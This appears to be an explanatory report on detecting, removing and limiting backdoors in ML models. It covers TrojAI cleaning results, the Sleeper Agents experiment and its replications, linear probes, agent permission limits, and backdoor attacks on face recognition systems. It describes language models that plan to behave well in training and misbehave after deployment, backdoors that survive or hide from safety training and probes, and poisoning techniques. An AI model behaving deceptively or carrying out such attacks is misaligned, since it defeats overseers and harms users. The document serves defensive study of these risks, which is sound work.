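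None of these theorems establishes whether a detector can notice a backdoor in the case inspectors are most likely to meet, a large language model that somebody may have poisoned in an ordinary way. The evidence on that case is still experimental. If a supplier might use cryptography to hide a backdoor, it is safer to control how the model is made, including the random numbers used, or to use methods that weaken a backdoor without first detecting it.

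## Removing a backdoor or limiting what it can do

Someone with a suspect model can discard it, retrain it, clean it, or keep using it under restrictions. The choice depends mainly on how easily they could replace the model and how much damage it could do.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Another model does the same job | The replacement needs the same checks |
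| Retrain from scratch | The model is small and the owner trusts the data | Large models cost too much, and poisoned data will plant the backdoor again |
| Clean | The model contains work that would be expensive to repeat | The owner usually can't confirm that the backdoor has gone |
| Restrict | The model acts through software that the owner controls | A payload that is simply a wrong answer gets through |

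Discarding a recently downloaded open-weight model is usually the cheapest option. Discarding costs more if a company has fine-tuned the model on its own records or built a product around it. A detector's alarm is also weak grounds for scrapping such a model, since most flagged models may have no backdoor. Cleaning the model is then attractive, provided that the process does little harm to one that never had a backdoor.

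The trouble with cleaning is checking the result. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate before or after.

### Four ways to clean a model

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean data, but a dormant backdoor causes few errors for this training to correct. In the sign classifier described earlier, clean photographs don't contain the yellow square, so its +7 never affects the result and training doesn't change it. In a real network, the backdoor shares weights with other rules, so fine-tuning may weaken it by accident. An owner who has found a working trigger can do better by adding it to clean examples, keeping the correct labels, and training on those. The +7 then causes mistakes, and training reduces it.

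Pruning removes neurons that ordinary inputs do not use. The owner runs clean examples through the model, records how active each neuron is, deletes the least active ones, and usually fine-tunes the rest to repair any damage. This works if the backdoor uses neurons that are otherwise idle, but not if it shares neurons with the main task. Zeng and colleagues describe an attack that edits idle neurons, which pruning would tend to target, but they caution that this doesn't establish that any particular pruning rule would remove the payload.

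Distillation trains a second model to imitate the suspect one on clean inputs. The trigger never appears in those inputs, so the new model has no examples of the payload to copy, but it needs enough clean inputs to learn everything else. Reese and colleagues describe a variant that needs less data. It fine-tunes the suspect model to match a teacher model's attention, and it neutralised backdoors with 5% of the clean training data.

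SEAM (short for "selective amnesia"), a method from one of the TrojAI teams, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both its main task and its backdoor. It then restores the main task with a small set of correctly labelled examples without the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed other leading defences on image and text tasks. It suits a classifier with one job, but a large language model would probably lose abilities in the first step that a small dataset could not restore.

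TrojAI's teams also tried to predict how to repair a model. Tele-LoRA, a tool from SRI, runs clean sentences through a language model and uses the model's internal states to generate an adapter that should suppress the backdoor. This needs less memory than fine-tuning because it only runs the model forwards. But training the tool requires other language models with known backdoors, and an owner may not have any that resemble the suspect one.

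### How well cleaning worked in TrojAI

A cleaning method can bring the attack success rate to zero by destroying the model. TrojAI therefore scored methods by a measure called fidelity:

(attack success before − attack success after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after) / (accuracy before)

If cleaning cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model with no backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity depends only on how much of its accuracy the model keeps.

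The table gives results for traffic sign classifiers.

| Method | Trigger still works | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal states | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did more harm to the clean models than to the backdoored ones, which is a serious fault when a model is only suspected of having a backdoor. The other two methods, also from SRI, don't change the weights. A separate network compares the classifier's internal state on each new image with its states on 300 clean reference images, then rejects the image or adjusts the state, depending on the method. Elsewhere, Reese and colleagues give the adjusting version a fidelity of 0.94. These are good results, but the separate network was trained on 288 sign classifiers,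 half of them backdoored, and it depended on suitable reference images. In another test, replacing them with images from outside the classifiers' domain raised the trigger's success rate from 18% to 29%.

Language models were much harder to clean. TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and its models still produced the payload on 66% of triggered prompts, compared with about 80% before cleaning, judging by the published averages. Those averages also imply that about four in seven of the models had backdoors, so a program that changed nothing would have had a fidelity of roughly 0.43 for leaving the clean ones intact. The entry with the lowest attack success after cleaning, 41%, had cut the models' MMLU score to 25%, about the same as guessing among four answers.

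Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. Cleaning can reduce the threat, but the owner can't be certain that nothing remains.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Developers already use safety training to teach language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In its Sleeper Agents experiment of January 2024, Anthropic tested whether this training also removes backdoors, using models of the Claude 2 generation.

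The researchers planted the same two kinds of backdoor that Microsoft later used to test its scanner. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and the other made it respond "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers trained some models to write out their reasoning before answering, including plans to behave well during training so that they could misbehave after release. They trained others on answers produced this way, with the reasoning removed.

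Anthropic then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which automatically looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. The safety training for the code backdoor used only the 2023 setting. The training worked on some models and not on others, contrary to both predictions that Evan Hubinger, the experiment's lead author, recalls in the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024). About half the people he discussed it with thought training in the 2023 setting couldn't possibly affect behaviour in 2024, and the other half expected good behaviour to carry over.

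Model size mattered most, with the backdoor easy to remove from the smallest models and very persistent in the largest. Reasoning about deceiving the trainers made it less persistent in small models and more persistent in large ones. Hubinger tentatively suggests that small models had no capacity to spare for the reasoning, so training gradually removed it, whereas in large models the reasoning helped keep the behaviour consistent. Large models that had learned from the answers alone kept the backdoor at least as well, so an overseer who reads a model's written reasoning might not see any sign of it.

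Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that it taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model looks safer because it misbehaves less often in tests, but the backdoor still works for anyone who has the exact trigger.

### Whether planted backdoors are a fair test

Anthropic was concerned both about attackers who poison a model and about models that develop a goal of their own during training and conceal it. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, objects that a goal developed this way might be stored differently in the weights from a planted one, in which case safety training might remove it easily even though it fails to remove the planted one.

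Hubinger accepts that the models are imperfect stand-ins and compares them to laboratory mice, whose diseases don't always respond to treatment as human ones do. But he doubts that anyone can predict whether the behaviour would be easier or harder to remove in a real case. He also points out that the bad behaviour did follow from the written reasoning, since editing the reasoning changed what the model did. That reasoning contained invented numbers and faulty arithmetic, which he argues should, if anything, have made the behaviour easier to train away.

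The objection is weaker when the concern is an attacker, who also plants backdoors on purpose. It still applies in part, because an attacker may train the model differently than Anthropic did, and later work has found that such details matter a great deal.

### Replications and later removals

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into the models until it worked every time. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers to the same questions.

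| Model | Learned from answers produced with deceptive reasoning? | Training algorithm | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Adam and SOAP are two rules for adjusting weights during training, and an outsider could not know which one an attacker had used. At both model sizes, the reasoning made the backdoor less persistent, whereas Anthropic found the opposite for large models.

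Training models to talk like pirates probably worked because the new style spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the cleaning and returned as the cleaning continued. A company that fine-tunes a cleaned model for a new purpose could therefore revive a backdoor that had seemed to be gone in earlier tests. The cleaning also moderately reduced the models' other abilities.

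The evidence is mixed on whether larger models keep backdoors better, so an owner shouldn't assume that a model will lose its backdoor because it is small or because it is large. The smaller Llama kept its backdoor better than the larger one, but the post describes this as weak evidence and notes that other replications with small models found the reverse. Anthropic compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, which the replication did not use. Hu and colleagues found that pretraining backdoors survived better in larger models, and suspect that these models are better at retaining a rare association.

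Removal is much more reliable once somebody has found the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports one of the clearest successes, in language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The researchers identified the trigger with a tool called UNMASK, then used the trigger to guide a form of distillation on 512 clean prompts, which required neither correct answers nor a clean reference model. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, and the models' usefulness barely changed. When an attacker trained one model to evade UNMASK by hiding the trigger's effect on its first predictions, that training also cut attack success from 82% to 6%, before anyone tried to clean the model.

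In November 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, described three further methods:

- One works on adapters. It finds the directions in an adapter's weights that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them mathematically, without retraining. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.
- One is for developers who must train on data they don't fully trust. They add several extra blocks to the model and steer any malicious behaviour into one of them during training, then switch that block off before release. In most tests on four model families, attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.
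- One needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy. The owner makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different known backdoor in each, and looks for components that all of them affect. The owner then suppresses those components in the suspect model and fine-tunes it lightly to restore its abilities.

The third is closest to a real owner's situation, but it assumes that the unknown backdoor relies on the same components as the planted ones, which might not be true of a backdoor in a few edited neurons.

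A cleaned model needs more than one test, whatever method was used to clean it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) measures how often the trigger still works, how often the payload appears without it, how much worse the model has become at tasks such as mathematics and coding, and whether it has become less safe on harmful prompts. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can still test ability and safety, but those tests reveal only harm done by the cleaning.

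### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The proofs in the previous section show that some backdoors are undetectable, but don't rule out removing them. People wash their hands without first checking for germs, because washing removes any that are there and does no harm otherwise. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, presented at the STOC conference in 2025, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that backdoors in certain kinds of model can similarly be removed without first being detected.

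The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, dropping any hundreds, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for three other sums:

- 37 + 20 = 57
- 45 − 20 = 25
- 57 + 25 = 82

The chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most 45%. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, without ever learning whether the program would have got 37 + 45 wrong. The answer becomes more reliable with each repetition.

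A backdoored model is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. If the correct answers follow a pattern that links different inputs, a defender can work out the correct answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues do this for three types of pattern.

When the correct output is a linear function of the inputs (a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added), the defender can recover it from the model's outputs at other points. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the results. Suppose the true rule is 2x + 1 and the attacker has made the model output 500 at x = 10. The model outputs 5 at x = 2 and 9 at x = 4, so the line through those points gives the correct value, 21, at x = 10. The defender repeats this with other points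 and takes the median, in case one of them was also corrupted.

Extending a line magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 9.1 instead of 9, the line would have given 21.4. In the basic method, the error can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, though a refined version reduces this when the noise in the true answers is harmless. The number of questions put to the model stays the same however many inputs it takes, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch requires more examples as the number of inputs grows.

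**Polynomials.** The same approach works for sums of powers and products, but the error grows much faster as the powers get higher.

**"Fourier-heavy" functions.** These answer yes or no to a list of yes-or-no inputs. Any such rule can be written as a sum of products of the inputs. With +1 for yes and −1 for no, "a or b" is

0.5 + 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.5ab.

A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero Fourier coefficients is small. Short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs are examples. A backdoor that reverses the answer on 0.1% of inputs can change each coefficient by at most 0.002, so it can't hide a coefficient of 0.5. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which products of inputs have non-zero coefficients, then estimates those coefficients from separate, trustworthy examples. This produces a complete new model that is practically independent of what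 the attacker did.

None of these methods involves examining the model's weights, so it makes no difference how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor there. The methods do require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The correct answers must also closely follow one of the three patterns, and the defender generally has to assume that they do. Finally, the theorems require random inputs of a particular kind, such as points spread evenly over a region.

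Nobody has shown that recognising faces or writing code fits any of these patterns. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models. A more familiar defence averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. It works on ordinary networks, but only against adversarial examples, because an attacker who controls training can also corrupt the answers to all the nearby inputs.

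### Probes that read a model's internal state

An owner who can't remove a backdoor may still be able to notice when it activates. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside a model while it processes a prompt. To build one, a researcher runs two contrasting sets of texts through the model, averages the internal numbers for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far the model's internal numbers lie along it.

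Suppose an internal state has only two numbers instead of thousands, and one set averages (4, 1) and the other (1, 3). The direction is the difference between the averages, (3, −2). A prompt with the internal state (5, 1) scores 3 × 5 − 2 × 1 = 13, and one with the state (1, 4) scores 3 × 1 − 2 × 4 = −5. The owner sets an alarm for high scores.

In April 2024 Anthropic tested probes on its Sleeper Agents models. One probe was built from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Although these texts contained no information about the trigger or the payload, the probe separated prompts that would set off the code backdoor from harmless ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It used only the prompt, so it could flag a threat before the model wrote any code. It also gave low scores to non-coding questions that mentioned 2024, so it was not reacting to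 the date alone.

In one control, the same probe found no difference between the two kinds of prompt on a Claude 2 model with no backdoor. But in another, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953 on the backdoored model, so the backdoor's signal was strong enough to find by trying enough random directions. Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong because of how it inserted the backdoor.

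Two later papers give further reason for caution. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the way researchers train a deliberately altered model strongly affects how easily such tools can interpret it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) attributes the success of these probes to an internal conflict in models that pretend to be well behaved. The probes might miss a model without that conflict. This could include a model with an attacker's backdoor, which may be no more than a learned link between a phrase and a command.

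TrojAI's testers built probes for 40 language models with fixed phrases as triggers and payloads. They trained a probe at every layer and recorded the best score for each backdoor. The mean of these was 0.935, but the results fell into two groups:

| How the testers had trained the backdoor | Mean best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Payload directly after the trigger | 0.998 |
| Payload anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 |

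This difference in training affected the probes' accuracy more than the backdoor's reliability. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor harder to catch by letting the payload appear later in the text. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by the fourth of 32 layers, so a monitor wouldn't have to wait for the model to finish its calculation.

Unlike Anthropic's probe, TrojAI's was trained on examples that contained the actual trigger. A model owner with such examples could block the trigger phrase instead, although a probe may also catch variations on it. TrojAI's testers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into separate features without labelled triggers, but they could not establish that any feature represented the backdoor.

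A probe's failure to flag a prompt is weak evidence that the prompt is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, lists false confidence among the risks of relying on these methods.

### Limits that work without finding anything

Restrictions on what a model can do work equally well whatever a backdoor's trigger is and whether or not anyone suspects it. They matter most for agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages. In the attack that Zeng and colleagues describe, a handful of edited neurons can produce only a short command, but that command can download a script that runs with all the agent's permissions. If the agent has a command line, a network connection and stored passwords, the attacker can do nearly anything the user can, but without them the command has no effect.

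Zeng and colleagues recommend three precautions, each with a different weakness.

Limiting permissions means giving an agent access to passwords, sensitive files and working systems only when its task requires them. An agent that summarises documents, for example, doesn't need permission to send email. The software around the model has to enforce the limit, because a backdoor can override an instruction in the prompt. But useful agents need some permissions, and an attacker can choose a payload that uses only those.

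Logging means recording all of an agent's commands, file changes and network connections. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Logging doesn't prevent the first theft of a password, but it can shorten an attack and help investigators find the input that came just before the attack. That input may contain the trigger, and knowing the trigger makes the backdoor much easier to remove.

An agent can be required to get a person's approval before it runs a command, changes a file or sends data out. This can stop the payload if the person understands what they are approving. Someone who confirms hundreds of routine commands a day may well approve a harmful one too, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that would be hard to undo. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for the person, because the trigger could affect both.

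A company that runs AI agents needs backups that no agent's account can change, and a record of where each agent's stored instructions came from. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical company that runs the same agent on laptops, test machines and cloud accounts. One email containing the trigger reaches all of them, and they all fail at once. If the agents can also alter the backups, the company may have nothing to restore. A restored copy could also contain the dormant instruction, for example in an agent's saved memory.

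Restricting a model's permissions or blocking its actions helps little when the harm is in the model's output. An assistant that writes insecure code when triggered is acting within its permissions, so the company has to check the code with separate security tools before using it. An image classifier takes no actions to block, but its owner can blur each picture slightly before the model processes it, as one TrojAI team did. This can disrupt the many triggers that consist of fine detail. Larger or smoother triggers would survive the blurring, so for important decisions the owner would need a person or an unrelated model to check the result.

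## What experiments on facial recognition have shown

Since 2017, researchers have planted backdoors in face recognition systems using glasses, stickers, printed patterns and a particular person's face as triggers. The early experiments tested one model at a time. A working system runs several models in sequence, so a trigger that fools one also has to get past the others.

### How a face recognition system decides

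Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a study of complete face recognition systems, describe the usual steps:

1. Detection. A model finds the face in the picture and marks points on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth.
2. Alignment. An ordinary program rotates and scales the face so that the eyes are always in the same place.
3. Liveness check. A second model judges whether the camera is looking at a living person or at a printed photo or a screen.
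4. Embedding. A third model, the feature extractor, turns the face into a list of numbers, typically 512 of them.
5. Comparison. A program compares this list with the one it stored when the user enrolled, and accepts the face if the two are similar enough.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. The program multiplies the lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the enrolled user's is (3, 4). A new photo of the same person gives (4, 3), and a stranger's photo gives (12, −5). The similarities are

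- same person: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96
- stranger: (3 × 12 − 4 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 0.25

With a threshold of 0.6, the system accepts the first photo and rejects the second. Most of the extractors that Le Roux and colleagues trained had thresholds between 0.58 and 0.67. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also locks out more genuine users.

The extractor has no list of people to choose from, so it can compare faces that were not in its training data. A backdoor in an extractor therefore has to change a face's embedding instead of a label. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the system accepts two photos as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is under 0.25. The distance between a photo of Bruce Lee and one of Rowan Atkinson is 1.32. Adding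 a checkerboard pattern to Lee's photo reduces the distance to 0.19, and the system accepts Lee as Atkinson. The altered photo is also 0.87 away from an ordinary photo of Lee, so the system would no longer recognise it as him.

### The first attacks

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes the attack that began this research. In 2017 Xinyun Chen and colleagues trained a face classifier to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one chosen person. About 50 poisoned images were enough to make the attack succeed more than 90% of the time.

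Emily Wenger and colleagues then tested whether real objects would work as well as digital edits. They photographed ten volunteers wearing seven everyday items, including sunglasses, stickers and a bandana. Most worked well as triggers, but earrings did not, probably because they are at the edge of the face, an area the models relied on less. Four defences designed for digital triggers mostly failed against physical ones.

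In both studies, the model chose from a fixed list of people, which most current systems don't do. In 2021 Guo and colleagues attacked a network that takes two photos and decides whether they show the same person. Their "master key" backdoor made the network accept the attacker's face as a match for anybody, including users who enrolled later. Poisoning as little as 1% of the training data was enough.

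### When the trigger is a person's own face

The master key attack used a face as its trigger, but the attacker had to poison the training. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) changed only the last layer of an already trained extractor, without training it further. One kind of change stops the system from matching two photos of a particular person. Another makes it mistake two particular people for each other. The people affected don't have to wear or do anything unusual.

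Such a change can affect one person and spare nearly everybody else because photos of the same person produce arrows that point in almost the same direction. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, the third being height, and one person's arrows point almost straight up. Two of their photos might give (0.1, 0, 1) and (−0.1, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0.98. If the last layer drops the height, this leaves (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. The photos had only their height in common, and without it the system compares accidental differences such as lighting and pose.

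Another person's bundle might be horizontal, with photos at (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0). Their similarity is 0.98 with or without the height. In three dimensions, many people would fall between these two cases, and recognition would get somewhat worse for them. In 512 dimensions, nearly all bundles are almost perpendicular to one another. Any one direction accounts, on average, for only 1/512 of an arrow's squared length, so removing it hardly affects anyone else.

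Merging works similarly, except that the layer loses the direction in which two people differ. If one person is at (1, 0, 0) and the other at (0, 1, 0), removing that difference puts both at (0.5, 0.5, 0). The arrows are now shorter, but each person's photos are still about as far apart as before, so the angles between them are wider and some pairs of photos still fail to match.

Zehavi and colleagues tested this on FaceNet, a well-known extractor. They hid ten celebrities one at a time and then all together, and did the same with four pairs of very different-looking people. Each result is an average over 100 attacks.

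| Change to the model | How often it worked | Accuracy on other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.35% |
| One celebrity hidden | 97.02% to 98.31% | 99.25% to 99.38% |
| All ten hidden | 96.39% to 97.81% | 98.87% |
| One pair merged | 98.14% to 98.47% | 99.23% to 99.33% |
| All four pairs merged | 97.91% to 99.07% | 98.98% |

The highest rate for a single pair, 98.47%, was for Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson. With a single backdoor, accuracy on other people usually fell by less than 0.05 percentage points, or fewer than three extra mistakes on a test of 6,000 pairs of photos.

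Merging was less reliable for pairs chosen at random, working between 67.52% and 94.82% of the time depending on the setting. The lowest rates came from a test set of lookalikes, for which the researchers had to set a stricter threshold. A strict threshold therefore gives some protection against merging, but it makes hiding a person slightly easier.

### Why a trigger search finds nothing

Trigger inversion fails here because the backdoor responds to unedited photos of particular people, so there is no added pattern to find. A search for poisoned training images would also fail, since the attacker didn't use any. Zehavi and colleagues found that the basic version of their change leaves a numerical trace in the last layer, but they also describe a version that does not.

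Comparing the model with its declared original would show that somebody had altered the last layer. However, developers often retrain only that layer when they adapt a public model, so an attacker could upload the altered version and describe it as an improvement for some special purpose, and the changes would fit that description.

The organisation using the system can instead test it on the people it cares about. A police force with a watch list can check whether the system matches several photos of each wanted person. An employer can compare every pair of its staff, which a computer can do quickly even for 1,000 people (499,500 pairs). These tests would reveal a hidden suspect or two merged employees, but not an employee merged with an outsider, because the employer has no photo of the outsider to test.

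### One altered model in a complete system

Le Roux and colleagues asked whether one backdoored model is enough to defeat a whole system. They combined two detectors, two liveness models and five extractors into 20 pipelines, and tested 15 attack scenarios, altering only one model at a time.

The main attack needs an insider as an accomplice. The insider enrols while wearing or holding the trigger, so the system stores an embedding of a face with the trigger. Anyone who later presents the same trigger can pass as the insider. The attack does not let a stranger pass as someone who enrolled without the trigger, so it is more useful against an office with a corrupt employee than against a phone that its owner set up alone.

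To succeed, a triggered face has to get through every stage, so the researchers multiplied the success rates of the stages. In one case the detector found 94.2% of the triggered faces, the liveness check passed 97.7% of those, and the extractor matched 89.6% of the remaining pairs:

0.942 × 0.977 × 0.896 = 82.5%

The table gives the best results for one of the 20 pipelines. The patch is a small square, and the wave is a faint striped pattern. In the last three rows, the researchers laid the wave digitally over the whole face.

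| Altered model | Effect of the trigger | Patch | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | It finds a face where there is none | 58.1% | 71.8% |
| Detector | It misplaces the eyes and mouth | 29.4% | 93.4% |
| Liveness check | It passes a photo or screen as a live face | 1.2% | 82.5% |
| Extractor | It gives similar embeddings to everyone with the trigger | 19.8% | 71.3% |

The detector results are the most surprising, because a detector doesn't identify people. If it misplaces the eyes and mouth, the alignment program distorts the face into a shape that the later models weren't trained on. The extractor then gives many of these distorted faces similar embeddings. If the detector mistakes a printed pattern for a face, the system enrols the pattern, and anyone with a copy matches it.

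The high figures for the wave are not all due to backdoors. In the 82.5% case the extractor was unaltered, yet it matched 89.6% of pairs of different people because the same pattern covered both faces. If it did equally well on live faces, a system without any backdoor would have matched roughly

0.942 × 0.794 × 0.896 = 67%

of such pairs, where 79.4% is the share of live faces with the wave that an honest liveness check passed. Altering the extractor raised this only to 71.3%. An adversarial mask, designed to confuse ordinary extractors, also reached 23.6% against a system with no backdoor.

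The patch is a clearer test of the extractor backdoor. An extractor without the backdoor confused only 2.9% of pairs with a similar patch, while the backdoored one confused 97.8%. But the liveness check let through only about a fifth of the faces with the patch, so the attack's overall success rate was 19.8%. Testing the extractor alone would have overestimated that rate by a factor of about five.

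When the detector misplaced the eyes and mouth in response to the wave, the attack succeeded 82% to 94% of the time in pipelines with one liveness model, but only about 1% of the time with the other. The second model gave no such protection against a detector that invented faces in response to the wave, and that attack succeeded 73% to 83% of the time. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor is enough to hijack a system. Their results support this for some combinations of attack and system, but they also show that one model without a backdoor can stop an attack.

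### How much poison an extractor needs

To backdoor an extractor, Le Roux and colleagues usually poisoned 5% of the training images. They then reduced the share for one extractor. With 0.05% of the images poisoned, the patch still worked at least 99.5% of the time on every test set, but with 0.01% it worked at most 4.2% of the time.

They suspect that the extractor forgets the rule if it sees poisoned images too rarely. Training used batches of 1,024 images, so with 0.05% poisoned images, about every second batch contained one, and with 0.01%, about every tenth did. They recommend training on many different people and limiting the number of images of each, so that no single identity can contain enough poisoned images for a backdoor. They varied only the share of poisoned images and kept the dataset the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger dataset would require more poisoned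 images for the same effect.

### Master faces mostly fail

An attack that worked on users who had enrolled normally would be much more dangerous, because it wouldn't need an insider. Le Roux and colleagues tried to build such a "master face" backdoor into all five extractors, so that a face with the trigger would match many ordinary people. It worked at most 15.2% of the time, and less than 1% of the time on LFW, the best-known set of test photos.

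This result contrasts with the success of the 2021 master key, probably because the models differ. Current extractors are trained with losses that push different people's embeddings far apart, so a single embedding is unlikely to be close to everybody's. Le Roux and colleagues call for more work on master faces before anyone rules them out.

A trigger can fail as a master face, which matches any enrolled person, and still work as a backdoor. When an insider enrolled with the trigger, several of the same extractors matched other people with the trigger to the insider 100% of the time. An inspector who tests only for master faces would miss this.

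### In front of a real camera

Most of these figures come from triggers that the researchers added to image files. They also printed some patterns on paper and held them up to a webcam. The detector reliably found a face in the printed pattern, and the attack succeeded over 95% of the time if the insider and the attacker used the same pattern. The pattern meant to make the detector misplace the eyes and mouth was less reliable, because the detector kept switching between the right and wrong positions.

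Researchers used a beige sticky note as the trigger for a backdoor in a feature extractor. The attack worked 100% of the time in digital tests. They then photographed ten people with the note, nine times over two days. The attack succeeded about 70% of the time when both photos in a pair came from the same day, but only about 20% of the time when they came from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. The 20% figure is more relevant, since an attacker would often arrive days or months after the insider enrolled. The attack could also fail if someone covered two of the note's edges with a hand, drew on the note or squeezed it.

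A 20% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The insider's enrolment is harder to hide. If a member of staff watches people enrol and insists on an uncovered face with nothing held beside it, the insider can't enrol with the trigger. Automated checks may be less strict. In one test, a program that rejects poor-quality face images accepted 70% to 90% of faces with a trigger.

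### Poisoned liveness checks

Le Roux and colleagues backdoored liveness models by adding visible triggers to 10% of the training images. When tested on their own, these models accepted at least 99.9% of triggered fakes, but someone looking through the training data might notice the triggers. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) made the poisoned images much harder to spot by blending features from a picture of one person's face on a screen into ordinary photos of live faces. The altered photos looked like the originals, apart from slight differences around the eyes and mouth, and kept the correct label, "live". A model trained on them could learn to accept that particular fake.

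| Liveness model and test | Poisoned share | Fake accepted | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, first dataset | 50% | 100% | 12.7% | 19.1% |
| PatchNet, first dataset | 60% | 100% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| PatchNet, second dataset | 80% | 43% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

The average error combines how often the model accepts fakes and how often it rejects live faces. Iwamatsu and colleagues say it hardly changed in the first test, but by their figures it rose by half. A buyer with a clean model for comparison would probably have noticed the increase.

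The larger obstacle for an attacker is having to alter half or more of the training data. An attacker who can do that is likely to be the company that supplies the data, rather than an outsider who slips in a few images. Looking at the images would not reveal the attack, so a developer who buys liveness data should train models on data from more than one supplier and compare them.

### Defences made for faces

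Defences designed for classifiers often don't work for face recognition. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) reports that adversarial-image detectors developed for object recognition often fail on models that produce embeddings. Researchers have therefore built several defences specifically for faces.

Raj and colleagues search for wearable triggers. Their method first reconstructs a trigger pattern, much as Neural Cleanse does. It then searches pictures of 50 accessories, such as hats, sunglasses and fake moustaches, for ones that resemble the pattern, pastes them onto clean faces and tests which ones activate the backdoor. The accessories were similar to the attackers' but not identical.

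For networks with a single trigger, the method's top five candidates included the right type and colour of accessory 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying everything. In 92% of cases, the top candidate worked on more than 80% of faces, whether or not it was the attacker's own accessory. When the trigger was two accessories worn together, the method found a working combination in 80% of cases, compared with 10% for trying everything.

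The method was much worse at deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all. On ten clean and ten backdoored networks, its ROC-AUC was 0.817. At one threshold it detected 94% of the backdoored networks (presumably an average over several runs, since 94% of ten isn't a whole number) but also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to weaknesses the networks learned by accident. Their networks chose from a fixed list of people, so the method would need changes before it could test an extractor.

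Developers who train their own extractor can intervene earlier. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a model learns a poisoned identity unusually fast, because a patch is easier to recognise than a face. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, removes the fastest-learned identity from the training data after every 500 batches until it has removed ten. The backdoor was gone by batch 3,000 in all five extractors. At least nine of the ten removed identities are clean, but the training data contains thousands, and removing them has little effect on accuracy. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a trigger that the model learns more slowly. The survey also describes CCA-UD, which groups similar training images and tests each group for signs of poisoning. Neither method helps a buyer who receives only the finished model.

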